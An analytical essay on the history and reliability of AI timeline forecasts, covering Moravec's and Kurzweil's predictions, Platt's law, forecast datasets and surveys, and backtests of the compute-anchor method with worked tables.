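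Moravec was less successful at predicting how engineers would get there. He thought existing techniques had about ten years left. He expected that towards the end of that period chips would start to include components that exploit the wave behaviour of electrons, and that these would gradually replace conventional transistors. But commercial chips still use them, and the cheap computing power that met his targets came largely from graphics processors, which do thousands of simple calculations at once. His more general argument, that chip makers with enough money at stake find solutions that already exist in laboratories, held up even though his example was wrong.

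Kurzweil extrapolated the same history but made a much less accurate forecast. On his figures, $1,000 should have bought 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2023. At the price of the RTX 4090, it bought about 5 × 10¹³ in standard arithmetic, roughly four hundred times less, and even the card's fastest low-precision mode fell short by more than a factor of ten. Kurzweil believed that the exponential growth of computing was speeding up. Moravec saw the same acceleration in his data and thought it might continue, but he did not rely on it for his predicted date.

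So Moravec's success with hardware doesn't show that anyone who drew the curve would have succeeded. Kurzweil's miss also shows that a date for AI can depend only loosely on the hardware forecast that accompanies it. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, it will run on machines that cost far more than $1,000, and his date will be right because developers spent more than he assumed, even though prices fell less than he predicted.

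### What Moravec predicted in 1988

The dispute about *Mind Children* is over when Moravec expected AI, not over its hardware figures. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec predict strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts," the date by which a supercomputer would have enough power. Several readers who commented thought the real Moravec had said something else.

Christiano quoted the sentence about the $10 million and $1,000 machines, and inferred from the surrounding text that Moravec expected AI to transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. Kokotajlo skimmed the book and found a prediction that personal computers would have human-equivalent power in forty years. He also found a description of a robot half a century ahead, whose reasoning would be "astonishingly better than a human's" and whose perception and movement would be about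 as good as ours. He found no earlier or more precise date for AI. Another reader had already cited a line in the book about human equivalence in forty years, and took it to mean intelligent machines by 2028, not just the hardware for them. A catalogue description of *Mind Children* (Moravec 1988) also gives his forecast as human equivalence in machines within forty years.

The essayist Gwern Branwen defended Moravec by pointing to his 1998 paper. Branwen argued that Moravec had predicted only that human-level computing power would cost $1,000 in the 2020s, with most of his trend lines reaching that point near the end of the decade. In Branwen's reading, Moravec treated cheap hardware as a prerequisite that would let serious research begin, and did not commit to how long people would then need to turn the hardware into a working mind.

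Yudkowsky replied that Moravec's 1988 prediction had begun to look less likely by 1998, and that Moravec might simply have updated a bad argument. Christiano called this uncharitable and probably a misreading.

The book's opening sentence supports Christiano: "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years." That means by 2038, and the sentence cannot be a later revision, because Kirkus Reviews (1988) quoted it when the book came out. Moravec's 2004 account also supports Christiano. He recalled giving up on an AI supercomputer before he wrote the book. If so, he had no reason to expect AI as soon as a supercomputer was fast enough. His memory was not perfect, however. He recalled forecasting a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030, but in the sentence Christiano quoted, he forecast a $1,000 computer by 2030.

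Yudkowsky's reading has some basis, because robots could be common in 2038 only if someone had built the first ones some years earlier. If hardware were the only obstacle, a rich enough laboratory might have done so around 2010. But 2010 is an inference from Moravec's theory, and the date he put at the front of the book is 2038.

Whether Moravec has already failed depends on which reading is used. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2032. On Yudkowsky's reading, Moravec predicted a wait of twenty-two years from 1988 and the actual wait was forty-four, so he was wrong by a factor of two. On Christiano's reading, he missed by two years and had warned of wide margins. On the book's opening sentence, he could be exactly right, because manufacturers would have six years to make the robots common.

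Moravec's date also moved little in the following decade, which suggests that he was not retreating from 2010. Platt (1995), in *Superhumanism*, reported that Moravec expected robots with human-level intelligence by 2040. Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, gave the same year and added that machines would surpass us by 2050. The main delay came later, when Moravec (2003), in an article for the *Encyclopædia Britannica*, said only that robots were likely to reach the human level within fifty years, which allows until 2053.

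### Which dates have passed

This section judges the forecasts by whether AI has reached human level as of October 2026. The leading systems can write and test software, hold a conversation on almost any subject, solve mathematical problems that most mathematicians could not, and work on a computer for hours with little help. They also make mistakes that a competent employee would not, and people still set their goals and check much of what they produce. Robots remain far behind, and no robot on sale can reliably do the housework in a home it has never seen.

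Experts disagree about how far current AI is from human level. Some think a few more years of the same progress will be enough. Others think present methods lack something essential, such as the ability to keep learning from experience, and that finding it could take decades. They also use different tests. A system may outscore most professionals on an exam and still be unable to do all of any one professional's job, so people who judge by exams will date human-level AI earlier than people who judge by jobs. Because no test is generally accepted, nobody can yet judge most of these forecasts right or wrong.

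| Forecast | What was to exist | Date | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | Machines equal to humans, "perhaps" | 1980s | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988, as Yudkowsky reads him | Strong AI | About 2010 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988, as Christiano reads him | AI that transforms the world | 2010 to 2030, with wide margins | Open |
| Moravec, 1988, opening sentence | Common robots with human intelligence | 2038 | Open |
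| Vinge, 1993 | Intelligence greater than human | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI | By about 2033 | Open |
| Moravec, 1999 | Robots with human-level intelligence | 2040 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Superhuman AI | 2020 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Legg | Human-level AI | About 2028 | Open |

Only the shortest forecasts have failed so far, partly because the dates of the others have not yet passed. If Legg and Kurzweil both turn out to be right about the end of the 2020s, those will not be two independent successes, because Legg has said that he formed his view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil. He accepted that computing power would grow exponentially for decades, expected the amount of data to do the same, and reasoned that learning methods able to use both would become steadily more valuable. Legg did add an explanation of how hardware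 would turn into ability, and it describes the past fifteen years well.

Vinge's forecast is hard to score because he worded it in two ways. He first wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, or by 2023. He then said, more specifically, that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The first forecast was probably wrong, and the second has a little over four years left. In 2010 he told an audience that he still stood by the second.

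Vinge also counted routes other than AI. The event might come from computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, from biological improvements to the brain, or from links between people and computers so close that the users could reasonably be called superhumanly intelligent. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test in existence. If that was true, a scientist working with an AI model is too low a standard for the event he had in mind, although a generous judge in 2030 might say that such a scientist already fits the last description.

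Yudkowsky's forecast of 2020 was clearly wrong. In his dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character says that this youthful guess and Moravec's were both too early because they counted the computation one brain uses and ignored the computation needed for training. The young Yudkowsky also hoped to bring the event about sooner, so his date was partly a plan.

Moravec also gave earlier dates for less capable robots, which can now be checked. *The Universal Robot*, a paper from the early 1990s, predicted that ten years of growth in computer power would make reptile-like machines possible. By the end of the decade, Moravec had moved the date to 2010. *Rise of the Robots* described machines as big as people, with minds like a lizard's, that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. They would need only 5,000 million instructions per second. Home computers passed that speed long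 ago, but the robots did not arrive in 2010 and are still not in ordinary use.

He was more accurate about the small robot vacuum cleaner, which he expected to come first and open a mass market. Such cleaners were on sale by 2003, and he credited them with "insectlike minds just sufficient to feel their way around a floor." His robot forecasts were about right for the simplest machine and at least sixteen years too early for the next one.

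### Whether AI followed the path he described

Moravec argued that AI progressed slowly before 1990 because researchers had been using the same amount of computing power for thirty years. In the 1950s a few centres had the largest computers of the day. Funding then fell and the number of research groups grew, so as computing became cheaper, more people got cheaper machines instead of more powerful ones. A typical AI program had about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times as powerful. From 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

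Moravec considered chess an exception because companies such as IBM and Cray lent their best machines to it for publicity, and chess programs kept improving while the rest of the field made little progress. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at a speed equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought this supported his estimate, since Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. That fraction has no other basis, so the agreement adds little support. The contrast between chess and the rest of AI is better evidence because it compares fields that had different amounts of computing power in the same years, although chess is also unusually easy to attack with raw speed.

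On this account, AI should advance quickly once somebody pays for large machines, which Moravec did not expect to happen. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on computing because they can sell copies of one trained system to millions of customers. Moravec knew that trained software could be copied, but he did not consider how this would affect the amount a developer would pay for a machine. If his theory of progress was right, this mistake made his predicted date for AI too late.

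Another mistake pushes the date the other way. Some supercomputers had passed 10¹³ operations per second by the early 2000s, and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out in her exchange with Mark Xu that the date Moravec estimated had already passed without human-level AI. Either the estimate of the brain's computing power was too low for the methods people had, or the delay between hardware and software is much longer than Xu's account allows. gwern compared the delay to seeds that need time to sprout, a metaphor Moravec had used, and gave the example of deep learning, which did not start as soon as hardware was cheap enough. This is reasonable, but forecasters can use a delay of unknown length to excuse almost any missed date.

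Vinge did at least predict a delay. He expected the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation," so that the first self-aware machines would run on hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. Moravec's 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power and the speed of today's largest computers are consistent with this. Vinge also said what he would expect if he was wrong. A minority at a 1992 workshop thought single neurons might be so powerful that computers were ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Vinge wrote that if this was true, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work, but hardware kept improving.

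Moravec expected machine intelligence to develop through the same stages as animal intelligence. In an exchange hosted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he said the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" in trying to copy only the conscious surface of human thought. He thought most human intelligence was unconscious and required trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. He therefore wanted to build robots that could move and perceive like reptiles, then like mice, monkeys and people. He compared human abilities to a landscape that a flood is slowly covering, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks.

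Developers of modern AI instead trained language models on text, which is about as close as a record can get to conscious thought, and the models learned to converse and write programs before robots could tidy a room. Moravec was right that this would take huge amounts of computation and knowledge, but wrong that a machine would need an animal's skills first. Conversation proved much easier for machines, relative to other skills, than he had expected.

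Hans Moravec proposed a test of his own forecast in *Rise of the Robots*. If greater computer power does not lead to human abilities, he wrote, we will someday find particular skills that robots cannot acquire even with enough power to match a whole brain. He estimated that matching a brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Roboticists have had that much for years, and skilled use of the hands is still a problem. He could reply that they have not had it for long, or have not had it inside the robot at a reasonable price. Because he never said how long the software should take to develop, the test is not yet decisive evidence against him.

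### Good compared with what?

Karnofsky thinks Moravec's forecast was impressive. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he took the prediction to be 2010 to 2020. He himself expected transformative AI around 2060, which would make Moravec wrong by forty years or more. He considered that good for a forecast made several decades ahead, about a technology far beyond anything that existed and with no known plan for building it. He also compared it with the usual opinion in 1988, which was that AI was nowhere close and could be ignored. Moravec's error would be smaller if AI arrived between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky appeared to expect. Karnofsky admitted that if he or Cotra had met Moravec in 1990, they would have chosen a later date, mainly out of general caution.

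He understated his argument by accepting something close to Yudkowsky's reading of the book. With 2038 as the forecast, the error shrinks to about twenty years even if AI does not arrive until 2060. Moravec also left direct evidence of the alternative view. He reported in 1998 that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at the idea of intelligent machines within a few decades and thought a few centuries more believable.

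The weakness is that Karnofsky judged Moravec against dates that were themselves forecasts. Karnofsky's own dates came partly from Bio Anchors, which uses a descendant of Moravec's method, so agreement between the two is not an independent check. He also did not count the failed forecast of the 1970s, and people remember Moravec today partly because he looks good, a problem that affects every forecaster in the table. The comparison with the scoffers depends much less on exactly when human-level AI arrives. If "a few centuries" meant at least two, they predicted 2198 or later, and their prediction will be closer than Moravec's 2040 only if human-level AI arrives after about 2120.

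## Whether AI is always predicted to be thirty years away

In the 1980s and 1990s, most people who calculated a date for AI chose one between twenty and fifty years ahead. Cotra did a different calculation in 2020 and got a median about thirty years ahead. Yudkowsky doubts that this is a coincidence. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he cites Platt's law, which holds that any forecast of human-level AI will put it thirty years after the forecast. If the law is true, the calculations may have had little influence on the forecast dates.

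### From a remark to a law

The law is named after Charles Platt, a journalist and science fiction writer. After making his thirty-year prediction in 1993, Vinge added that Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. Vinge therefore gave fixed years as well, because the deadline for AI "within thirty years" moves later each time someone repeats the prediction.

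As Vinge reported it, Platt's remark was about how long enthusiasts had been promising AI, not how far away they said it was. Early forecasts also varied. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* records that in 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, expected machines to do any human work within twenty years, while the statistician I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, thirty-five years away. Yudkowsky suspects that Vinge put thirty years in his abstract as a joke about Platt's remark. If he did, Vinge's forecast, one of the law's best-known examples, is not independent evidence for it.

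In Yudkowsky's dialogue, before his character has heard how Open Philanthropy's report works, he asks whether it puts AI about thirty years away. Told that the median is 2050, he suggests that the model had enough adjustable assumptions to produce a figure people had already settled on for psychological reasons. Cotra had to choose how much weight to give each of her six anchors, and different weights could have moved her median by decades. David Dalrymple, who saw some value in the report, described the weights as tuned to give a date that readers would find plausible, but he offered no evidence that Cotra had chosen them for that reason.

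### Why a constant gap would be suspicious

A calculated date for AI should stay the same as the years pass. Suppose a forecaster in 1990 thinks that computers must improve by nine orders of magnitude and will gain three every ten years, so she predicts AI in 2020. By 2000 computers have gained three of the nine, and a second forecaster using her figures should say twenty years. To say thirty, he must assume a requirement a thousand times higher than hers, or slower growth. He may have a good reason, as Cotra did when she counted the compute needed for training. But if forecasters revise their assumptions every decade by just enough to get back to thirty years, they are probably choosing the answer first and fitting the assumptions to it.

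Yudkowsky thinks forecasters choose thirty years because it sounds reasonable. His character Humbali unintentionally shows why. A median much more than thirty years away seems to Humbali like a confident claim that AI won't arrive in the next thirty years, and a much earlier one seems like a confident claim that it will. Thirty years therefore seems modest no matter when the forecast is made.

A constant gap can also be innocent. In AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, researchers at AI Impacts, a project that studies when human-level AI will arrive, point out that some reasonable expectations look the same after time passes. For example, a person might think that AI has a 2.3% chance of arriving in any given year, provided it has not arrived already. The median wait is then

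ln 2 ÷ 0.023 ≈ 30 years

and it is still thirty years if nothing has happened a decade later. This excuse suits someone who thinks AI depends on an unpredictable discovery. It doesn't suit a compute-anchored forecaster, who claims that hardware is closing a measurable gap and so should expect the wait to shrink. A constant gap would therefore count more heavily against forecasts from computing power than against guesses.

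### What the collected predictions show

Two researchers at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint for ranges and the median answer for surveys.

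In this set 34 of the 95 forecasts, or 36%, put AI sixteen to twenty-five years ahead. This cluster is centred nearer twenty years than thirty, and most forecasts fall outside it. Forecasts often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala mention a common explanation for the cluster, that predicting AI in about twenty years makes a forecaster's work seem important but cannot embarrass them during their current career. They also tested another explanation, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only twelve gave a date within five years of their expected death.

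Armstrong and Sotala drew two stronger conclusions that have not held up. One was that experts and non-experts gave almost identical answers. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column of their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then recounted an edited version of the data by profession. Among people working specifically on general AI, 54% of forecasts were for dates ten to twenty-five years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. Nearly as many of the other researchers' forecasts were for dates more than seventy-five years away.

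Armstrong and Sotala drew their other conclusion from fifteen forecasts that had already failed. The predicted waits for AI in these forecasts were distributed much like those in the whole set, so they thought recent forecasts probably shared the same faults. AI Impacts objected that short forecasts fail first. If equal numbers of people in 1990 had predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years, only the first two groups would have been wrong by 2015. The failed forecasts would then have shorter waits than the full set even if forecasters' habits hadn't changed. Because the two distributions were similar, later forecasters had probably been choosing shorter waits than earlier ones, which is evidence against a constant gap between the date of a forecast and the date it predicts for AI.

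AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how its researchers then revised the collection. They removed duplicates, survey summaries and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and added some missing forecasts, which left 65. They also replaced Armstrong's midpoint rule, recording instead the earliest year from which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not. Armstrong's rule could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the two phrases probably mean much the same.

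On this measure the median wait was thirty years, consistent with Platt's law. The correlation between the year of a forecast and the length of the wait was 0.13. If every forecaster had predicted the same date, the waits would have shrunk by a year each year and the correlation would have been −1. The absence of such shrinkage is the best statistical support for the law, but it is not strong, because most of the forecasts were made less than twenty years apart, and over so short a period a few very distant dates can hide a trend.

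The older forecasts fit less well. All six from before 1980 were shorter than the thirty-year median, which would happen only 1.6% of the time if each had an even chance of falling on either side. AI Impacts also found a 1970s survey of sixty-three people, by the AI researcher Donald Michie, with a median of fifty years. The survey apparently offered no choice between twenty and fifty, so the median is rough, but it suggests that the six optimists did not represent the field. People who volunteer a forecast in public tend to have something exciting to say, and AI Impacts found that they predicted AI about a decade earlier than similar people in surveys.

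Matthew Barnett tested the law more informally in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He drew a line on a graph of the AI Impacts data, thirty years ahead of each forecast date, and did no new coding. Judging by eye at first, he thought the law was "pretty much empirically validated," at least for a half-joking law. Charlie Steiner, another reader, noted that the data were thin before 1994 and that the median since then looked closer to thirty-five years.

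Karnofsky disagreed with Barnett. He thought a trend line fitted to the points would not run close to Platt's line and would have predicted a wait of more than thirty years for Bio Anchors. As Alexander reported in his 2022 review of the dispute, Barnett agreed that this was worth checking. He fitted an ordinary regression line, conceded that it supported Karnofsky, and then fitted another without the forecasts for dates after 2100. Those few forecasts skew the data. In the AI Impacts version, the median date is 2037 but the mean is 2067, because a few people gave dates centuries away. An ordinary trend line follows the mean, whereas a reader looking at the graph tends to ignore the outliers. Thirty years fairly describes the middle forecast, but individual forecasts vary too much for it to predict any one of them well.

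### Whether the gap has shrunk

These collections end around 2015, before most of the recent progress in AI. Surveys and forecasting sites allow a newer test, although they define human-level AI differently and ask different people.

| Survey or site | Date | 50% year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50 conference | 2006 | 2056 | 50 |
| AGI-09 conference | 2009 | 2040 | 31 |
| Winter Intelligence Survey | 2011 | 2050 | 39 |
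| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | 2032 | 6 |

The clearest evidence comes from the AI Impacts surveys of researchers, in which the predicted wait for AI fell from forty-five years to eighteen between 2016 and 2024. The wait would have fallen by only eight years if the predicted date had stayed the same, and it would not have fallen so far if researchers always said thirty years. They were evidently reacting to something, most likely the performance of new AI systems, though the surveys don't show that they calculated their forecasts.

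Metaculus, a site where members of the public post forecasts, puts the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, reports a much longer wait in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It set a high standard, asking about AI that beats nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its experts gave a median of 2050, assuming that such AI arrives before 2100, which they thought 80% likely. That implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so their unconditional median would be later. The gap has shrunk for most of these groups, but one careful panel's forecast could still be close to Platt's thirty years.

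Kokotajlo is a useful case because he used Cotra's framework with his own estimate of the compute required. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his past statements. His median was 2030 in November 2020, 2029 in 2021 and 2027 by the end of 2022, and it was still 2027 in January 2025. He was not always describing quite the same event, but the time remaining until his median date fell from ten years to two. For the last two of those years he kept the same date, as a forecaster who has calculated one should if nothing has changed his mind.

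### The right answer for a while

Karnofsky had another reply to Yudkowsky, which holds even if forecasters do keep saying "a few decades." He thinks this has been a good answer for the last few decades. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, a forecast of twenty to forty years would have been right at any time from 1995 to 2015, roughly the period when most of the forecasts in the AI Impacts collection were made. The same forecast would have been wrong in 1965 and would be wrong today. On this assumption, the clustering of forecasts isn't a sign of error, but it doesn't show skill either, because someone who gives the same answer every year will eventually be right.

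None of these analyses separates forecasts based on computing power from the rest, so nobody has tested the law on those forecasts alone. The best-known examples go against it. Kurzweil has kept to 2029 and Legg to about 2028, so their waits have shrunk from nearly thirty years to two or three. Armstrong and Sotala quote Kurzweil calling his date one of his "key (and consistent) predictions." The wait returned to thirty years when Cotra made a new calculation with a much higher computing requirement. If the law applies to forecasts from computing power at all, it applies to each new attempt rather than to forecasters who keep their original dates.

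Kokotajlo and Adam Shimi disagreed about how much of this matters. Shimi argued that Yudkowsky's case would be just as strong if nobody had ever predicted AI in thirty years. He is right about the main objection, that nobody knows how much compute AI requires, because it doesn't depend on what past forecasters said. Kokotajlo thought the law added a reason to suspect that unconscious bias had guided Cotra's choice of assumptions. He said there would be less reason to suspect this if forecasts had typically been ten or sixty years out. The recent surveys weaken that suspicion because they show that people do change their answers. Karnofsky also noted that readers of Cotra's report got medians ranging from under fifteen years to his own forty. Evidently the model doesn't always lead to an answer of thirty years, though such a wide range also shows how much the answer depends on who uses it.

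Open Philanthropy's character in the dialogue defends the method more directly, claiming that it would have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years too. If that is true, the thirty-year wait predicted in 2020 was a coincidence, and someone using the method in 1990 would have predicted a wait of sixty years.

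## What the method would have predicted in earlier decades

Anyone can check the claim that the method always gave a date of about 2050 by running it with the figures people had in an earlier year. Forecasters call this a backtest. But the person running the test already knows what happened, and that could influence which values they choose for the method's several inputs, each of which has more than one reasonable value.

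### What the tester has to fix in advance

The most important input is the compute requirement. A test of the method as of 1988 can use Moravec's figure of 10¹³ operations per second, which he published that year, but not Cotra's figures for training a brain-sized network. In 1988 researchers could train neural networks only about three layers deep.

Anyone testing the method on earlier decades must also assume a budget for computing. If the cost of computing halves every eighteen months, a budget a hundred times larger makes the predicted date ten years earlier, so someone who chooses the budget after seeing the outcome can remove most of the error from a missed forecast.

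The hardware trend should come only from data available at the start date, but that data can support more than one trend line. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, gwern noted that the steepest trend line in Moravec's 1998 graph reached cheap human-level computing power in about 2020, years before the others.

The discount for better methods is harder to reconstruct, because a forecaster in 1988 had no study like the one Cotra used. As Astral Codex Ten explains, she started from a finding that the computation needed to train an image-recognition program to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. She chose a slower rate for transformative AI because she expected progress to be easier on a simple, well-understood problem like image recognition.

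The discount also assumes that the older methods would have worked with some finite amount of compute, which Yudkowsky doubted for Go. When Vanessa Kosoy raised the same doubt about 2020 methods and human-level AI, Kokotajlo answered that 10³⁵ operations would probably be enough, and said Cotra put the chance at about 50%. Anyone applying the method to 1988 would have to make the same judgment about three-layer networks.

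Finally, the tester should include every anchor that people took seriously at the time, even those that now look foolish. Otherwise the backtest only measures how well the anchors that still look reasonable did.

### Five start years and four anchors

The dates in this section are new calculations, not published forecasts. Each assumes that a buyer spends $10 million on a machine and runs it for 10⁸ seconds, about three years. The first calculation also assumes that the budget never grows and methods never improve.

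| Start year | Speed of a $10 million machine (operations per second) | Where the speed comes from | Assumed time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 4 × 10⁸ | Moravec's forecast for 2010, worked backwards | 18 months |
| 1998 | 2 × 10¹¹ | The largest supercomputers, about 10¹² for roughly $50 million | 12 months |
| 2006 | 4 × 10¹³ | Virginia Tech's $6 million cluster of 2004, brought forward two years | 18 months |
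| 2012 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | Titan, an American government supercomputer, about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ for $97 million | 18 months |
| 2020 | 10¹⁶ | Cotra's price of $1 for 10¹⁷ operations | 30 months |

The halving times for 1988 and 1998 are the ones Moravec used or reported. Those for 2006 and 2012 come from the usual version of Moore's law, and the one for 2020 is Cotra's assumption.

Two of the anchors are speeds. Moravec's was 10¹³ operations per second and Kurzweil's was 2 × 10¹⁶. The other two are totals, so the machine has to complete them within its working life. A brain running at Moravec's speed for 10⁹ seconds, about thirty-two years, performs 10²² operations, and a machine would need a speed of 10¹⁴ to do the same in three years. Evolution's 10⁴³ operations, the figure in Yudkowsky's dialogue, would need a speed of 10³⁵. The date is then

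start year + halving time × log₂(speed needed ÷ speed available)

In 1988, Moravec's anchor required 25,000 times the available speed. Reaching it would take 14.6 doublings, or twenty-two years, which gives 2010. This agrees with his own hardware forecast only because the starting speed came from that forecast.

| Start year | Running a brain, 10¹³ per second | Running a brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ per second | One lifetime, 10²² in total | Evolution, 10⁴³ in total |
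|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2010 | 2026 | 2015 | 2120 |
| 1998 | 2004 | 2015 | 2007 | 2077 |
| 2006 | Already passed | 2019 | 2008 | 2113 |
| 2012 | Already passed | 2017 | Already passed | 2110 |
| 2020 | Already passed | 2023 | Already passed | 2178 |

The dates for 1988 span 110 years, although they all use the same machine, budget and trend. The dates in the evolution column also move by a century between 1998 and 2020, mostly because the assumed halving time rises from twelve months to thirty. With a halving time of eighteen months instead of twelve, the 1998 date for evolution would be 2116.

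In 1988 the natural choice was Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, since his argument was the best known. Ten years later he had raised the estimate to 10¹⁴ instructions per second, which gives 2007 with these inputs. His published date was in the 2020s because he was predicting when a $1,000 machine would reach that speed. Dividing the budget by 10,000 means the price of computing must halve about thirteen more times. At one halving a year, the date becomes 2020, which matches the steepest of his trend lines.

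By 2006 a forecaster could choose between two estimates based on biology. Kurzweil's gave 2019, while the person in Yudkowsky's dialogue who counted the computation done by evolution would have got 2113. Nothing in the hardware data favoured one over the other. Someone who tests the method now but remembers only one of these estimates will conclude either that it pointed to the near future or that it ruled AI out for a century, depending on which one they remember.

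In 2012 a $10 million machine had passed two of the anchors and was within a factor of ten of a third. A forecaster could have announced that AI was five years away, or decided that the smaller anchors were wrong and moved to a larger one. Cotra faced the same situation in 2020 and gave most of the weight to estimates of the computation needed to train a large network, which none of the four columns represents. Forecasters drop an anchor once hardware has passed it and AI has not arrived, so the anchors still in use always give future dates. This could produce something like Platt's law even if nobody was choosing a comfortable date.

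### Whether the answer was always 2050

The Open Philanthropy character in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* says its report supports the claim about 2050. The real Karnofsky was more cautious in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, where he wrote that if he and Cotra had been talking to Moravec in 1990, they would not have made estimates like today's, because "we didn't have enough information at the time for this to make much sense." Cotra also based her estimate of the required computing power on the methods of 2020.

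Still, the claim about 2050 can be reconstructed. Alexander's review rounds Cotra's central requirement to 10³³ operations. If better methods had been halving the requirement since 1988 at the rate Cotra assumed, once every two and a half years, it would have been about 7,000 times higher in 1988. The next table uses the same machines, hardware trends and fixed $10 million budget as before, but lets the requirement fall.

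| Start year | Requirement with that year's methods (operations) | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 7 × 10³⁶ | 2051 |
| 1998 | 4 × 10³⁵ | 2037 |
| 2006 | 5 × 10³⁴ | 2047 |
| 2012 | 9 × 10³³ | 2045 |
| 2020 | 10³³ | 2057 |

The character is right, at least with these inputs. The predicted dates stay within about ten years of 2047, even though the start years span three decades.

But two of the inputs, the requirement of 7 × 10³⁶ operations and its halving every two and a half years, come from 2020, and nobody in 1988 had a reason to believe either. The calculation runs an answer reached in 2020 backwards along a fairly steady trend, so it comes out near that answer, as it would with any other. If the 2020 requirement had been 10²⁸ operations, Cotra's adjusted figure for a human lifetime, the same five start years would give dates from 2025 to 2037. Those dates agree with one another about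 as well as the first set does, but they contradict it.

Agreement between forecasts from different start years therefore tests the trend in computing power, not the estimate of how much computing power AI requires. The running-a-brain column in the earlier table shows this. A forecaster starting in 1988 would have expected machines to reach Moravec's speed by 2010, and one starting in 1998 would have expected it by 2004. A $6 million machine did reach it in 2004. The method dated the hardware consistently, but AI did not arrive when the hardware did.

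Even with the same brain-based estimate of the computation required, 10³³ operations as of 2020, the forecast date depends on what else is included. Cheaper chips alone would make the training run affordable in 2095. If better methods also reduce the computation needed, the date becomes 2057. If the budget also grows to $100 billion by 2040, which is roughly what Alexander says Cotra's assumptions implied, the date becomes about 2040.

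Alexander tried changing Cotra's inputs. He gave more weight to the lifetime and evolution anchors and none to the long-horizon network, and cut the largest acceptable budget from 1% of GDP to 0.1%. He also assumed lower economic growth, a slower fall in hardware prices and faster progress in methods. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes "don't really do much." This is somewhat reassuring, but several of his changes pushed in opposite directions. Smaller budgets and a slower fall in hardware prices delay AI, while faster progress in methods and more weight on the lifetime anchor bring it closer. Making only the changes that delay AI would have moved the median further.

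Alexander also showed how easily a forecaster can reach a chosen year. He imagined a Victorian scientist who expects people to travel through space once their ships are as large as the Moon. The longest ship in 1858 was about 200 metres, and ship length had been doubling every fifteen years. Alexander took the Moon to be 350 kilometres across, to within a factor of ten. He rounded the doubling time up to eighteen years because the 1858 ship was unusually long for its date, and got 2052, the same year as Cotra's median. He admitted that he had fudged the numbers. Without the rounding, the forecast is 2020. With the rounding and the Moon's real diameter of about 3,500 kilometres, it is 2112. Each adjustment is easy to defend on its own, and a reader who saw only the calculation would not know which ones the scientist had made after seeing the result.

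### Choosing the trend afterwards

Yudkowsky expected Open Philanthropy to say that its model fitted the past well. His dialogue leaves its reasons blank, noting that he can't predict them, but he answers anyway. When people show him models that claim to predict when things will happen, he says, he usually thinks the models would have made "garbage predictions" if he had had to use them in the past without hindsight. A later observer can search a thousand possible trends and find one that events followed. He lived through the years before 2020 and does not recall people predicting the shape of AI in that year. If anyone is still reasoning about the matter in 2040, he expects somebody to show that everything since 2020 happened on trend, but nobody can know today which trend that will be.

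Yudkowsky compares such a model to a theory that a coin always lands heads on a certain kind of occasion. If the theory does not define those occasions exactly, its proponent can argue about whether each toss counts after seeing how it landed, and may do so without noticing. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he might not know how to operate Open Philanthropy's model, and that someone more skilled with it might have predicted the past very well.

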